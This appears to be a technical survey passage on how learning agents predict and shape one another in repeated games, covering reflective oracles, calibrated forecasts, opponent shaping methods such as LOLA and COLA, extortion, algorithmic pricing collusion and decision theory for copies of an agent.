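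At least one player therefore makes a bad prediction in every round. The full theorem covers players with any discount factor below 1. It applies to two-player zero-sum games whose equilibria all use every action, after a small random amount has been added to each payoff. With probability one, some player never learns to predict, and play does not approach equilibrium.

Players who look ahead could use more complicated strategies, which makes the proof harder. Foster and Young first show that if both players predicted well, neither could expect to earn much more than zero, so both would have to randomise for many rounds in a row. Each would then be indifferent between playing one action in all those rounds and playing the other. That indifference again requires an exact coincidence in the payoffs, which has probability zero.

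The result does not contradict Harsanyi's purification argument, in which small private bonuses produce the equilibrium proportions. That argument can apply to repeated play only if the players receive new bonuses every round. Here their tastes never change, so the same history always leads a given player to the same action.

The theorem still allows an outside observer to forecast average behaviour. Under fictitious play, for example, the frequencies of the players' actions in matching pennies approach equilibrium. *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that in games with private information, the right concept is an equilibrium of the players' beliefs instead of their actual strategies.

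Foster and Young's proof also assumes that agents optimise exactly. Agents with an entropy bonus can randomise between actions even when the expected payoffs aren't exactly equal, so they can still predict each other correctly at a quantal response equilibrium. Developers often train agents with such a bonus, so the theorem is a weaker objection to mutual prediction in trained agents than in perfectly rational ones.

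### Reflective oracles

For about two decades after Kalai and Lehrer's paper, nobody knew of a large set of strategies that contained best responses to beliefs about itself. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015, and Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used them to construct such a set in 2016. The 2016 paper focused on agents that do not know which game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues completed the proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting.

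The main obstacle is infinite regress. If Row predicts Column by running Column's program, and Column's program does the same to Row's, neither program ever finishes. An oracle, in the theory of computation, is an imaginary device that answers a program's queries immediately. A reflective oracle answers queries of this form:

Does program *T*, on input *x*, output action *a* with a probability above *p*?

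The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. For a program that might never finish, the oracle also assigns the missing probability. Program *T* may query the oracle, even about its own behaviour.

Random answers at ties prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output Heads with probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs Tails, and if it always answers no, the program outputs Heads, so either answer is wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs Heads with probability exactly one half, and at that value the oracle may answer at random. A fixed-point theorem, related to the one Nash used to prove that equilibria exist, guarantees that an oracle can answer all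 possible queries consistently.

Agents use the oracle to choose their actions. Suppose two short-sighted agents play matching pennies for a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and each knows the other's program. If Column shows Heads with probability *q*, Heads earns Row *q* and Tails earns 1 − *q*. Row constructs a program that outputs Heads with probability

½[*q* − (1 − *q*) + 1] = *q*

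and queries whether this probability is above one half. Row shows Heads if the answer is yes and Tails if it is no.

A definite yes from the oracle would make Row show Heads every time. Column would then always show Tails, so *q* would be 0 and the answer would be wrong. A definite no fails in the same way. The oracle can be consistent only by answering at random with even odds, which makes both agents show Heads half the time. This offers one solution to the indifference puzzle. Neither agent has a reason of its own to mix in the equilibrium proportions, but the oracle's answers are consistent only if both do.

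Wyeth and colleagues then consider agents that know the game but not each other's programs. They construct a prior that gives some weight to every strategy a program can carry out with the oracle's help, including every computable strategy. A best response to this prior is itself one of these strategies. Each agent's prior therefore contains a grain of truth, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In repeated matching pennies, short-sighted agents of this kind end up playing each side with a probability of about one half.

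Agents can also converge without knowing the game, or even that other agents exist. An ordinary Bayesian agent may fail to converge because it believes that exploring is too dangerous and so never finds out otherwise. Wyeth and colleagues instead use Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. With this method, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response approaches one.

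### How the oracle avoids the impossibility theorems

This set of strategies violates purity, one of Nachbar's four conditions. One strategy in the set works through a list of all programs. In round *t*, it queries whether the *t*-th program would show Heads with a probability above one half, then plays Tails if the answer is yes and Heads if it is no. If the *t*-th program is deterministic, the strategy is certain to differ from it in round *t*. Every deterministic strategy in the set therefore at some point picks an action that this strategy would never pick there, so step 5 of the evil-twin proof fails.

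Wyeth and colleagues give two answers to Foster and Young. First, their own agents' payoffs must be computable, and a number drawn from a continuous distribution almost never is. Second, they argue that the oracle can make the expected payoffs of two actions exactly equal, because the agents' beliefs cover programs that sometimes never finish, and the oracle's choices about those programs affect expected payoffs.

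These answers reconcile the two results by excluding the random payoffs that Foster and Young assume. But nothing in an ordinary training run adjusts the agents' beliefs to make the expected payoffs of two actions exactly equal. For trained agents, approximate optimisation is a more plausible way around Foster and Young's theorem.

Computing the oracle would also be impractical. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce approximations that converge to the right answers, but there is no way to compute how close each approximation is. At stage *k*, the program in the proof assigns probabilities to the answers to the first *k* queries on a list, in steps of 1/2^*k*, and checks them for consistency by running the relevant programs for *k* steps. If it finds no consistent assignment, it backtracks. With two actions, there are already about 10³⁰ possible assignments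 at stage 10, when the relevant programs have run for only ten steps.

All the agents must also share one oracle, although many different reflective oracles exist. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. Conitzer and Sandholm's algorithm similarly requires all agents to compute the same equilibrium before play starts. Nachbar had already concluded that agents can both predict and optimise only if much of the coordination happens before they begin to learn. The shared oracle seems to be an example of such prior coordination.

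### Calibrated forecasts

Agents that can't fully predict each other may still reach a weaker goal. *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism, in which agents hold only partial models. An older approach requires only that forecasts be calibrated. When an agent gives Heads a probability of 30 percent, Heads should come up in about 30 percent of those rounds, and likewise for every other forecast.

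Calibration is much easier to achieve than accurate prediction. If an opponent strictly alternates Heads and Tails, forecasting a 50 percent chance of Heads in every round is perfectly calibrated but misses the pattern. However, no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated against every opponent. An opponent can make any such rule miscalibrated by playing Tails whenever the forecast for Heads is above 50 percent and Heads otherwise, so that no forecast matches how often Heads follows it. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that an agent can solve this by slightly randomising its forecasts, as long as the opponent cannot see the randomised forecast before it acts.

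Foster and Vohra also proved in 1997 that if all agents play best responses to calibrated forecasts, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. The argument is short if each agent always responds to the same forecast with the same action.

1. Take all the rounds in which Row played some action *a*, and group them by Row's forecast.
2. Because the forecasts are calibrated, Column's actual frequencies in each group match the forecast, and *a* is a best response to that forecast.
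3. Row could therefore not have earned more, in any group or in all of them together, by replacing *a* with another fixed action.
4. The same holds for every action of both agents, which is the definition of a correlated equilibrium.

In matching pennies, the forecast is precise because the only correlated equilibrium gives each of the four cells a probability of one quarter. The forecast is less precise in Shapley's game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, where the Nash equilibrium and an equal mix of the six cells with nonzero payoffs are both correlated equilibria. Calibration therefore allows the same range for the agents' combined reward (2 to 3 per round) as no-regret learning does.

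### Testing and discarding hypotheses

Foster and Young showed in 2003 that agents can come close to a Nash equilibrium if they give up Bayesian updating. Each agent adopts one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy and plays an approximate best response to it. It occasionally tests the hypothesis against recent play and, if the hypothesis fails, draws a new one at random. With suitable settings, the agents play an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game in all but a small share of rounds. The method is uncoupled, meaning that no agent needs to know another's payoffs.

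In matching pennies, suppose Row hypothesizes that Column shows Heads 70 percent of the time. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.5, Row responds by showing Heads 83 percent of the time. If Column actually shows Heads half the time, a test of 1,000 rounds will find about 500 Heads instead of 700, so Row will reject its hypothesis. If Column hypothesized that Row shows Heads half the time, Column will reject its hypothesis too, because Row shows Heads 83 percent of the time. Both hypotheses can keep passing only if each matches the other agent's response, which in this game requires both to be close to 50 percent.

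The agents find this pair by random search. If each draws its hypotheses from 21 values between 0 and 100 percent, they need on the order of 21² (441) tests to find the right pair. If they also allow for opponents that respond to the last round, each hypothesis contains four probabilities, and the search takes on the order of 21⁸ (38 billion) tests. Even after the agents find an equilibrium, an unlucky sample can make one of them reject a correct hypothesis and restart the search. Requiring stronger evidence to reject a hypothesis makes this rarer, but it also lets the agents keep wrong hypotheses for longer.

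## Forecasting agents that shape each other's learning

An agent can try to predict how its opponent will learn, as well as what the opponent will do next. The opponent learns partly from the agent's actions, so an agent that foresees this may accept a lower reward now to teach the opponent a habit that brings the agent a higher reward later. Researchers call this opponent shaping. It matters most in repeated general-sum games, where knowing that play will reach an equilibrium helps least in predicting what the agents will do.

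### How many equilibria repetition allows

An agent's minmax payoff is what it earns when its opponents try to minimise its payoff and it responds as well as it can. No equilibrium gives an agent a lower average payoff than this, and by the folk theorem, nearly all feasible averages above it can be achieved in equilibrium. To sustain these averages, the agents follow a schedule of actions that yields them, and if one agent departs from the schedule, the others hold it to its minmax payoff from then on.

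In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the minmax payoff is 1. Suppose the schedule repeats every three rounds, with both agents cooperating twice, then Row cooperating while Column defects. Row averages 2 and Column 3.67. If the punishment is permanent defection and γ is at least 0.75, neither agent gains by leaving the schedule, although Column exploits Row in every third round. To predict whether the agents will reach this equilibrium, full cooperation or permanent defection, a forecaster needs information besides the payoffs, most obviously how the agents learn.

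(In matching pennies, repetition adds no new payoffs. Each agent's minmax payoff is 0 and the payoffs cancel, so every equilibrium still averages 0.)

### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced a shaping rule called LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy parameters and *V*₁ and *V*₂ their expected total rewards.

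1. A naive learner climbs its own reward as if the opponent were fixed: θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁*V*₁.
2. A LOLA agent assumes that the opponent is about to take a naive step of its own, Δθ₂ = η∇₂*V*₂. It therefore tries to maximise *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).
3. If the step is small, this is approximately *V*₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂*V*₁.
4. The opponent's step depends on θ₁. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, while treating ∇₂*V*₁ as a constant, gives

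θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁*V*₁ + δη(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂

In the new term, ∇₂*V*₁ measures how agent 1 would benefit from a change in the opponent's policy, and ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which the opponent learns.

In the *xy* game, with equal step sizes, this gives the same update as gradient ascent with policy prediction, so it produces the same inward spiral. The two rules differ in the prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues use payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. If only one agent defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other does.

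In a single round the new term is zero, because cooperating lowers Column's payoff by 1 whatever Row does. With memory, Row can influence what Column learns. Suppose Row cooperates with probability *r* after Column cooperates and *s* after Column defects, while Column's own play ignores Row's. By cooperating, Column loses 1 now and gains 2γ(*r* − *s*) on average in the next round, so its learning moves towards cooperation when 2γ(*r* − *s*) is above 1. The LOLA term gives Row an incentive, absent in naive learning, to widen the gap between *r* and *s* so that Column learns to cooperate. The gap is widest at *r* = 1 and *s* = 0, which is tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last action.

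The experiments used agents that remember one round, with 50 training runs for each pairing. In each pair, both agents used the same rule.

| Rule | Tit-for-tat in prisoner's dilemma | Average reward | Equilibrium play in matching pennies | Standard deviation of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% | 0.02 |
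| Naive, sampled gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, sampled gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% | 0.06 |

(The 20.8 percent does not mean that a fifth of the naive pairs cooperated. Their average reward of −1.98 is almost exactly that of permanent defection.)

So the same rule led to mixing in one game and to reciprocity in the other. But these agents had access to their opponents' parameters. In the Coin Game, a grid world in which a player loses 2 points when the other player takes one of its coins, LOLA agents with this access took coins of their own colour about 80 percent of the time. When they had to estimate the opponent's policy from its actions, they did so about 60 percent of the time.

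### When both agents look ahead

A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when the opponent also uses LOLA. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) studies the consequences in several games. In one, agent 1 chooses *x* and agent 2 chooses *y*, and their losses are (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x* and (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y* respectively. The squared term penalises both agents when the sum is large, while the linear term rewards each agent for raising its own number.

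Two naive learners stop when *x* + *y* = 1. If they start with equal numbers, each then has a loss of 0. A LOLA agent predicts that the other agent will lower its number when the sum gets too large, so it raises its own. With exact look-ahead steps of size 0.1, two LOLA agents stop at a sum of 1.31, and each has a loss of 0.41.

One possible repair is to assume a LOLA opponent instead of a naive one, then an opponent that assumes a LOLA opponent, and so on. In this game with a look-ahead of 1, the predicted steps roughly double with each level and never settle. Willi and colleagues instead look for a pair of update rules *f*₁ and *f*₂ that are correct about each other. Writing *L* for an agent's cost and α for the size of the look-ahead, the rules must satisfy

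*f*₁ = −α∇₁*L*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + *f*₂), *f*₂ = −α∇₂*L*₂(θ₁ + *f*₁, θ₂)

at every pair of policies. Their method, COLA, trains two neural networks to make the two sides of each equation match.

Willi and colleagues prove that consistency does not eliminate LOLA's overreaching, which researchers had suspected was caused by its false assumption. In the game above, with α = 0.1, one consistent pair of rules stops at a sum of 1.17, where each agent's loss is 0.20. This is better than LOLA but worse than naive learning. Each agent correctly predicts that the other will keep its number unchanged, and either could lower its loss by reducing its own number if the other's stayed the same. Neither does, because each also correctly predicts that the other would respond by raising its number.

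This is a direct counterexample to the idea that mutual prediction leads to an equilibrium of the underlying game. The proof that correct predictions imply a Nash equilibrium also assumes that each agent plays a best response to its prediction, but shaping agents optimise against the other agent's reaction.

Consistency made learning more stable. In matching pennies with a look-ahead of 10, LOLA mostly failed to converge, while COLA converged quickly. In the prisoner's dilemma, every method ended in defection at a low look-ahead. At a high look-ahead, COLA found a noisy strategy similar to tit-for-tat with close to the best total reward, although its networks still fitted the consistency equations poorly.

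### Extorting a learner

Add 2 to every payoff in the LOLA experiments' prisoner's dilemma, so that mutual defection pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays 1. Let Row cooperate 80 percent of the time after Column cooperates and never after Column defects. If Column cooperates in a share *q* of rounds, Row cooperates in 0.8*q* of them, and the average payoffs are

Column: 2(0.8*q*) − *q* = 0.6*q*

Row: 2*q* − 0.8*q* = 1.2*q*

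A learner in Column's position does best at *q* = 1, where it earns 0.6 and Row earns 1.2, more than Row would get from mutual cooperation. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that policies with a one-round memory can fix the ratio between the two agents' gains in this way, whatever the opponent does. They called such policies extortion.

Row's policy is not a best response to an opponent that always cooperates, because defecting every time would earn 2. The policy works because Column is learning and would stop cooperating if Row stopped rewarding it for doing so.

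Agents can learn to extort by ordinary reinforcement learning if an episode is long enough to include the opponent's updates. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) train agents this way in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, without giving them access to the opponent's parameters or learning rule. The main difficulty is assigning credit, because a naive learner typically updates on a batch of *B* parallel games. One action changes the learner's update by only about 1/*B*, but that update then affects all *B* of the following games. The correct gradient therefore divides rewards from the current game by *B* and averages later rewards over the whole batch. Some earlier methods gave the current game too much weight, which obscured the benefit of shaping.

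Two extortioners initially do badly against each other. If both use the 80 percent policy, each agent's chance of cooperating falls by a fifth every round, and both end up earning about 0. But each faces a partner that rewards cooperation. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises it by 0.8 · 2 = 1.6 on average one round later, so a patient agent gains by cooperating more. As both learn this, they defect less. Meulemans and colleagues propose that this is why LOLA agents cooperated. However, if an agent becomes so cooperative that it no longer punishes defection, its partner has a reason to defect.

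On this account, agents need to meet some naive learners during training, because naive learners make extortion profitable. Once agents have learned to extort, cooperating with each other becomes profitable.

### Cooperation from a mixed training pool

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents can reach the same result without a special shaping rule. A network that reads the history of a game can adapt to its opponent during the game while its weights stay fixed. This in-context adaptation might replace the naive learner's weight updates and make the agent just as open to extortion.

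Their agents were small recurrent networks that played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed policies, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. Each fixed policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

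The researchers tried two training methods. One was A2C, with each agent as an independent learner. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward, and then chooses actions by

π(*a*) ∝ *p*(*a*) · exp(β*Q*(*a*))

where *p* is the network's prediction of the agent's own action. *Q* is the expected reward, which the agent estimates by simulating the next 15 rounds inside the network. A PPI agent is thus close to the explicit predictor that the equilibrium model imagines, although it also predicts itself.

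With both methods, agents in the mixed pool converged to cooperation across ten random seeds. Two changes to the training each produced mutual defection instead:

- **Revealing the opponent.** The agent received the fixed policy's probabilities, or a signal that it was facing another learner, at the start of the game. It no longer had to work out from play whom it was facing.
- **Removing the fixed policies.** The agent trained only against another learner. (For PPI, the researchers also replaced the initial training data, which had come from games between fixed policies, with random actions.)

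The payoffs, the number of rounds and the learning algorithms were the same in all three conditions, so a forecaster who knew only these could not have predicted which groups would cooperate.

A further experiment built up the proposed mechanism in stages.

1. Weis and colleagues trained a PPI agent only against fixed policies. Within a single game, it learned to identify its opponent and approach a best response.
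2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion: it exploited the first agent's tendency to adapt and took the larger share of the reward.
3. They then trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within games, and the weight updates reinforced the change until both agents cooperated.

The results with A2C were less clear. In the second stage, the new agent earned about 1.25 per round, compared with about 0.9 for PPI, but its irregular play looked more like a complicated attack on one opponent than regular extortion. In the third stage, A2C agents at first moved towards cooperation, but with some random seeds they later fell back into defection. The mechanism therefore seems real but unreliable, at least when two extortioners train without the rest of the pool.

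The result is also hard to reconcile with the equilibrium model. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, defection is the best action in that round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Every Nash equilibrium of the 100-round game leads to defection in every round. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as an approximation to an endless game, arguing that networks this small cannot exploit the ending. If so, larger networks might cooperate less in the same game.

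It is unclear how far the finding extends. The experiments cover one game with two players and two actions, where cooperation is easy to recognise and reciprocate. They do not include other proportions of fixed opponents, or exploiters trained specifically against the finished agents. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models, which adapt in context and train on very varied behaviour, may come to cooperate in the same way. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the ablations are some reason for caution, because giving the agents more information about their opponents was enough to destroy cooperation.

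### Shaping with language models

In experiments so far, opponent shaping has led language-model agents both to exploit their opponents and to cooperate with them. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained agents over periods that included their opponents' learning updates. The agents steered their opponents into exploitable behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken, and improved coordination in the stag hunt. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made initially cooperative language models opportunistic. A shaping rule called Advantage Alignment raised their joint rewards while keeping them hard to exploit.

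Advantage Alignment avoids LOLA's second derivatives. An action's advantage, *A*, is how much more it earns than the policy earns on average from the same situation. With two agents, the rule replaces agent *i*'s advantage at time *t* with

*A*_i(*t*) + βγ · [Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) *A*_i(*k*)] · *A*_j(*t*)

where β sets the strength of shaping. If the game has recently gone better than expected for agent *i*, the bracket is positive and training favours actions that also help agent *j*. If it has gone worse, training favours actions that hurt *j*. This builds something like tit-for-tat into the learning signal, so cooperation under this rule is weaker evidence that self-interested agents find reciprocity for themselves.

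*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) applies the same rule to a simulated market in which companies can spend money to reduce climate risk. The agents achieved higher total wealth than agents trained with PPO. However, climate spending first had to be made 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because at the original setting selfish and socially minded agents behaved almost alike, which left no dilemma for shaping to resolve.

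### Shaping beliefs and discovering update rules

In games with hidden roles, an agent can influence others without changing how they learn. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that an agent is a spy. The agent then takes an action that spies take 30 percent of the time and loyal players 60 percent. By Bayes' rule, the observer's estimate falls to 25 percent.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) differentiates through several such updates, as LOLA differentiates through a learning step. A second network estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each combination of observers' beliefs. Depending on the rewards, the agent may learn to conceal or reveal its role.

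In Avalon, a game in which spies try to sabotage a team's missions, agents using the method won 56 percent of games when they modelled each observer separately, compared with 34 percent for PPO. The other results are much less certain. In a rescue game, agents that looked three steps ahead won 20.5 percent of games, with a standard error of 13.8 points, compared with 10.1 percent for PPO. Agents that looked five steps ahead won only 6.6 percent, perhaps because errors in the modelled beliefs accumulate. The agents had trained alongside their opponents, so the experiments do not show how well the method works against opponents they had not trained with.

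In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) use training to find the learning rule itself. After each 20-round match, a network takes the agent's own experience as input and outputs a change to the agent's policy for each possible outcome of the previous round. The network is trained to maximise the agent's reward over a lifetime of 100 matches. The opponent is a copy of the agent in 40 percent of lifetimes, a naive learner in another 40 percent, and a player that almost always cooperates or almost always defects in the rest. Later training adds opponents built to exploit the rule.

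In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the discovered rule ends up cooperating in 16.4 percent of rounds against a naive learner, which cooperates in 92.9 percent. When the rule plays a copy of itself, both agents cooperate in 99.8 percent of the final rounds.

The first result is harsher than ordinary extortion. The naive learner earns at most 0.63 per round at those frequencies, although always defecting would guarantee it 1. A fixed policy could not keep a learner at that payoff for long, because the learner would discover that defecting earns more. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by replaying the games with the agent's final policy fixed from the start, and the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds. The constant changes in the agent's policy keep the naive learner cooperating, so a forecaster who examined only the last saved policy would miss this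 effect.

The discovered rule had the highest average score in a tournament across five games, but it does not always shape other agents' learning. In the Coin Game it became almost identical to a plain policy-gradient method, probably because the researchers allowed the rule only to rescale that method's steps.

### Pricing algorithms

Agents without a shaping rule can also learn to reward and punish each other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning and remembered the last round's prices. The sellers could not communicate, and each learned only from its own profits. In most settings, their average profits ended up 70 to 90 percent of the way from one-round equilibrium profits to monopoly profits.

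To find out why, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. Its rival then cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the old level. The punishment usually made the first cut unprofitable, as in the equilibria of the folk theorem. The algorithms took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far too many for a shop to train them from scratch in a real market, though a developer could train them in simulation first.

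Later researchers disagree about how much of this is reciprocity. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices stayed high when an algorithm updated its estimates only for the price it had charged, but fell close to the competitive level when it also worked out what its other prices would have earned. Abada and Lambin attributed similarly high prices to too little exploration, which can leave sellers at high prices that none of them has learned to undercut. High prices alone therefore do not show that the algorithms punish each other, but this is easy to check by forcing one algorithm to cut its price and observing how the others respond.

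Outside these simulations, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations that had apparently adopted pricing software. In areas with two competing stations, margins rose when both had adopted it, but not when only one had. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that language-model sellers quickly reached high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on how high those prices were.

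Naive policy-gradient agents mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma, while Q-learning sellers that also remember only one round often keep prices high. Both learn independently, so a forecaster cannot assume that independent learning leads to the equilibrium of the one-round game.

### Choosing a learning rule is itself a game

Developers can choose their agents' learning rules strategically. The average rewards from the LOLA experiments define a game between two developers, with the row developer's reward first:

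| | Naive | LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

LOLA is the better choice whatever the other developer picks. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that assumes its opponent uses LOLA. Against a LOLA agent it earned −1.17, while LOLA earned −1.04 against the same opponent. If both developers choose LOLA, neither has a reason to switch to another rule in this small set. The ranking depends on the game, though. In the *x* + *y* game, two LOLA agents both do worse than two naive ones.

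A learning equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game whose strategies are learning rules. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in the early 2000s. It is a stricter test of a learning rule than convergence, and *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) shows this with a very small example.

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Top** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
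| **Row: Bottom** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Top is always better for Row, and Column's best response to Top is Right, so the only equilibrium gives each player 13. Suppose Column's learning rule is uncoupled, meaning it ignores Row's payoffs, and reliably finds equilibria. If Row always plays Bottom, Column can't distinguish this game from one in which Bottom is Row's best action, so Column must learn to play Left. Row then gets 15 instead of 13, and Column's payoff falls to 7.

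Schipper calls this strategic teaching, and proves that it defeats every uncoupled rule that converges to equilibrium whenever the game has a pure equilibrium. Averaged over two-player games with a pure equilibrium, a teacher can earn at least what it would get by committing to an action first and letting the opponent respond, which is more than it earns by converging. Hart and Mas-Colell's earlier theorem did not rule out random search rules that find equilibria. Schipper's result shows that a developer whose rival uses such a rule has a reason to deploy something else. There are exceptions, such as games in which one outcome is best for everyone.

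A learning rule can discourage this kind of teaching by punishing it. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché construct agents that learn two policies, one to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards and one to minimise the other agent's reward. After each episode, an agent tests whether a cooperative learner would plausibly have acted as its partner did. If not, it punishes the partner by using the second policy for one episode. In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, pairs of these agents reached the highest joint reward. So did one of these agents paired with an opponent that knew the test's threshold and defected whenever it expected to escape detection.

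These agents need to see each other's rewards and to announce when they are punishing. Their developers must also choose compatible objectives, since an agent that maximises the sum of the two rewards may look like a defector to one that maximises the smaller reward. The game between developers also has many equilibria, for the same reason that the repeated prisoner's dilemma does.

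## Accounting for copies and for agents that are themselves predicted

Most of the forecasts so far multiply one agent's probabilities by the other's, which is correct only if the agents choose independently. Copies of one network, or agents that draw on the same random numbers, may not. An agent's opponents may also react to a prediction of its policy instead of to its actions. Both situations are common because self-play trains an agent against itself, and companies often deploy one model in many places where others can study it.

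### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and knows this. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

If the agent treats its choice and the copy's as independent, and the copy cooperates with probability *q*, then cooperating earns 2*q* and defecting earns 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*. Defecting earns 1 more whatever *q* is, so the agent should defect.

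We can now treat the agent's choice as evidence about the copy's choice. If the copy takes the same action as the agent with probability *s*, cooperating earns 2*s* on average and defecting earns *s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − 2*s*. Cooperating is better if *s* is above 3/4. An exact copy that always takes the same action as the agent has *s* = 1, so cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1.

Philosophers call the first calculation causal decision theory and the second evidential decision theory. Defenders of the causal view argue that the agent's cooperating may be evidence that the copy cooperates, but cannot affect what the copy does. They add that a friend who could see the copy's action would advise the agent to defect, whether the copy cooperated or defected.

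Defenders of the evidential view point out that agents who follow it earn more against copies of themselves. Meulemans and colleagues add that the causal calculation treats an action as an intervention from outside the world the agent is modelling. This is reasonable if the agent is separate from that world. But a copy runs the same computation as the agent, so an agent that ignores the evidence that its own choice provides predicts the copy less accurately.

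(Functional decision theory also recommends cooperating, because the agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the computation that both copies run. Its difficulty is to define what would have happened if a deterministic program had produced a different output.)

A forecaster doesn't need to settle this dispute, only to work out which calculation training reproduces. Suppose two Q-learning agents share their weights but explore with separate random numbers. When one tries defecting, the other's action doesn't change, so defecting earns about 1 more and both learn to defect. If they also share random numbers, every round ends in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. They then estimate the value of cooperating at 2 and of defecting at 1, and learn to cooperate.

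### How shared random numbers defeat mixing

Suppose that in matching pennies each agent's program draws a number between 0 and 1 every round and shows Heads if the number is below one half. If both programs start their random number generators from the same seed, they draw the same numbers. The coins always match, so Row wins every round, even though each agent plays the equilibrium mix and would pass any test of how often it shows Heads.

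The effect can also occur when the policies differ. If Row shows Heads 60 percent of the time and Column shows Heads 30 percent of the time, Row loses 0.08 per round on average with independent draws. With shared draws, the coins match whenever the shared number is below 0.3 or at least 0.6, which is 70 percent of the time, so Row wins 0.4 per round on average.

A mixed strategy therefore protects an agent only if its random draws are private. Developers often fix seeds to make runs reproducible, which makes it easy to give two agents the same draws by accident.

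Copies also have trouble when they need to act differently. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. Copies with the same input and the same random draws always earn 0. If they draw independently, they earn at most one half on average. If each copy's input includes which player it is, they can learn to differ every time and earn 1.

### Agents that predict their own actions

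Meulemans and colleagues developed a theory of agents that treat their own actions as evidence. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and updates them on what it observes. Their *embedded* agents have beliefs about whole universes, where a universe λ gives the probabilities of the agent's own actions as well as of its observations. Taking an action therefore changes the agent's beliefs:

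*w*(λ | *h*, *a*) = *w*(λ | *h*) · λ(*a* | *h*) / ρ(*a* | *h*)

Here *h* is the history so far, *w* is the agent's belief in each universe, and ρ(*a* | *h*) is the probability the agent gave to its own action *a*, averaged over all universes. The agent uses the updated beliefs to predict its next observation and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under those predictions. Meulemans and colleagues call this policy an embedded best response.

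For example, suppose an agent thinks two universes are equally likely. In one, each player independently cooperates with probability 90 percent, and in the other, each independently cooperates with probability 10 percent.

1. Before acting, the agent expects the other player to cooperate with probability 50 percent.
2. If the agent considers cooperating, its belief in the cooperative universe rises to 90 percent.
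3. The other player then cooperates with probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 82 percent. By the same calculation, this falls to 18 percent if the agent defects.
4. Cooperating earns 2 · 0.82 = 1.64 and defecting earns 3 · 0.18 + 0.82 = 1.36, so the agent cooperates.

An agent that didn't update on its own action would keep the estimate of 50 percent. It would expect 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it would defect.

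### Embedded equilibria

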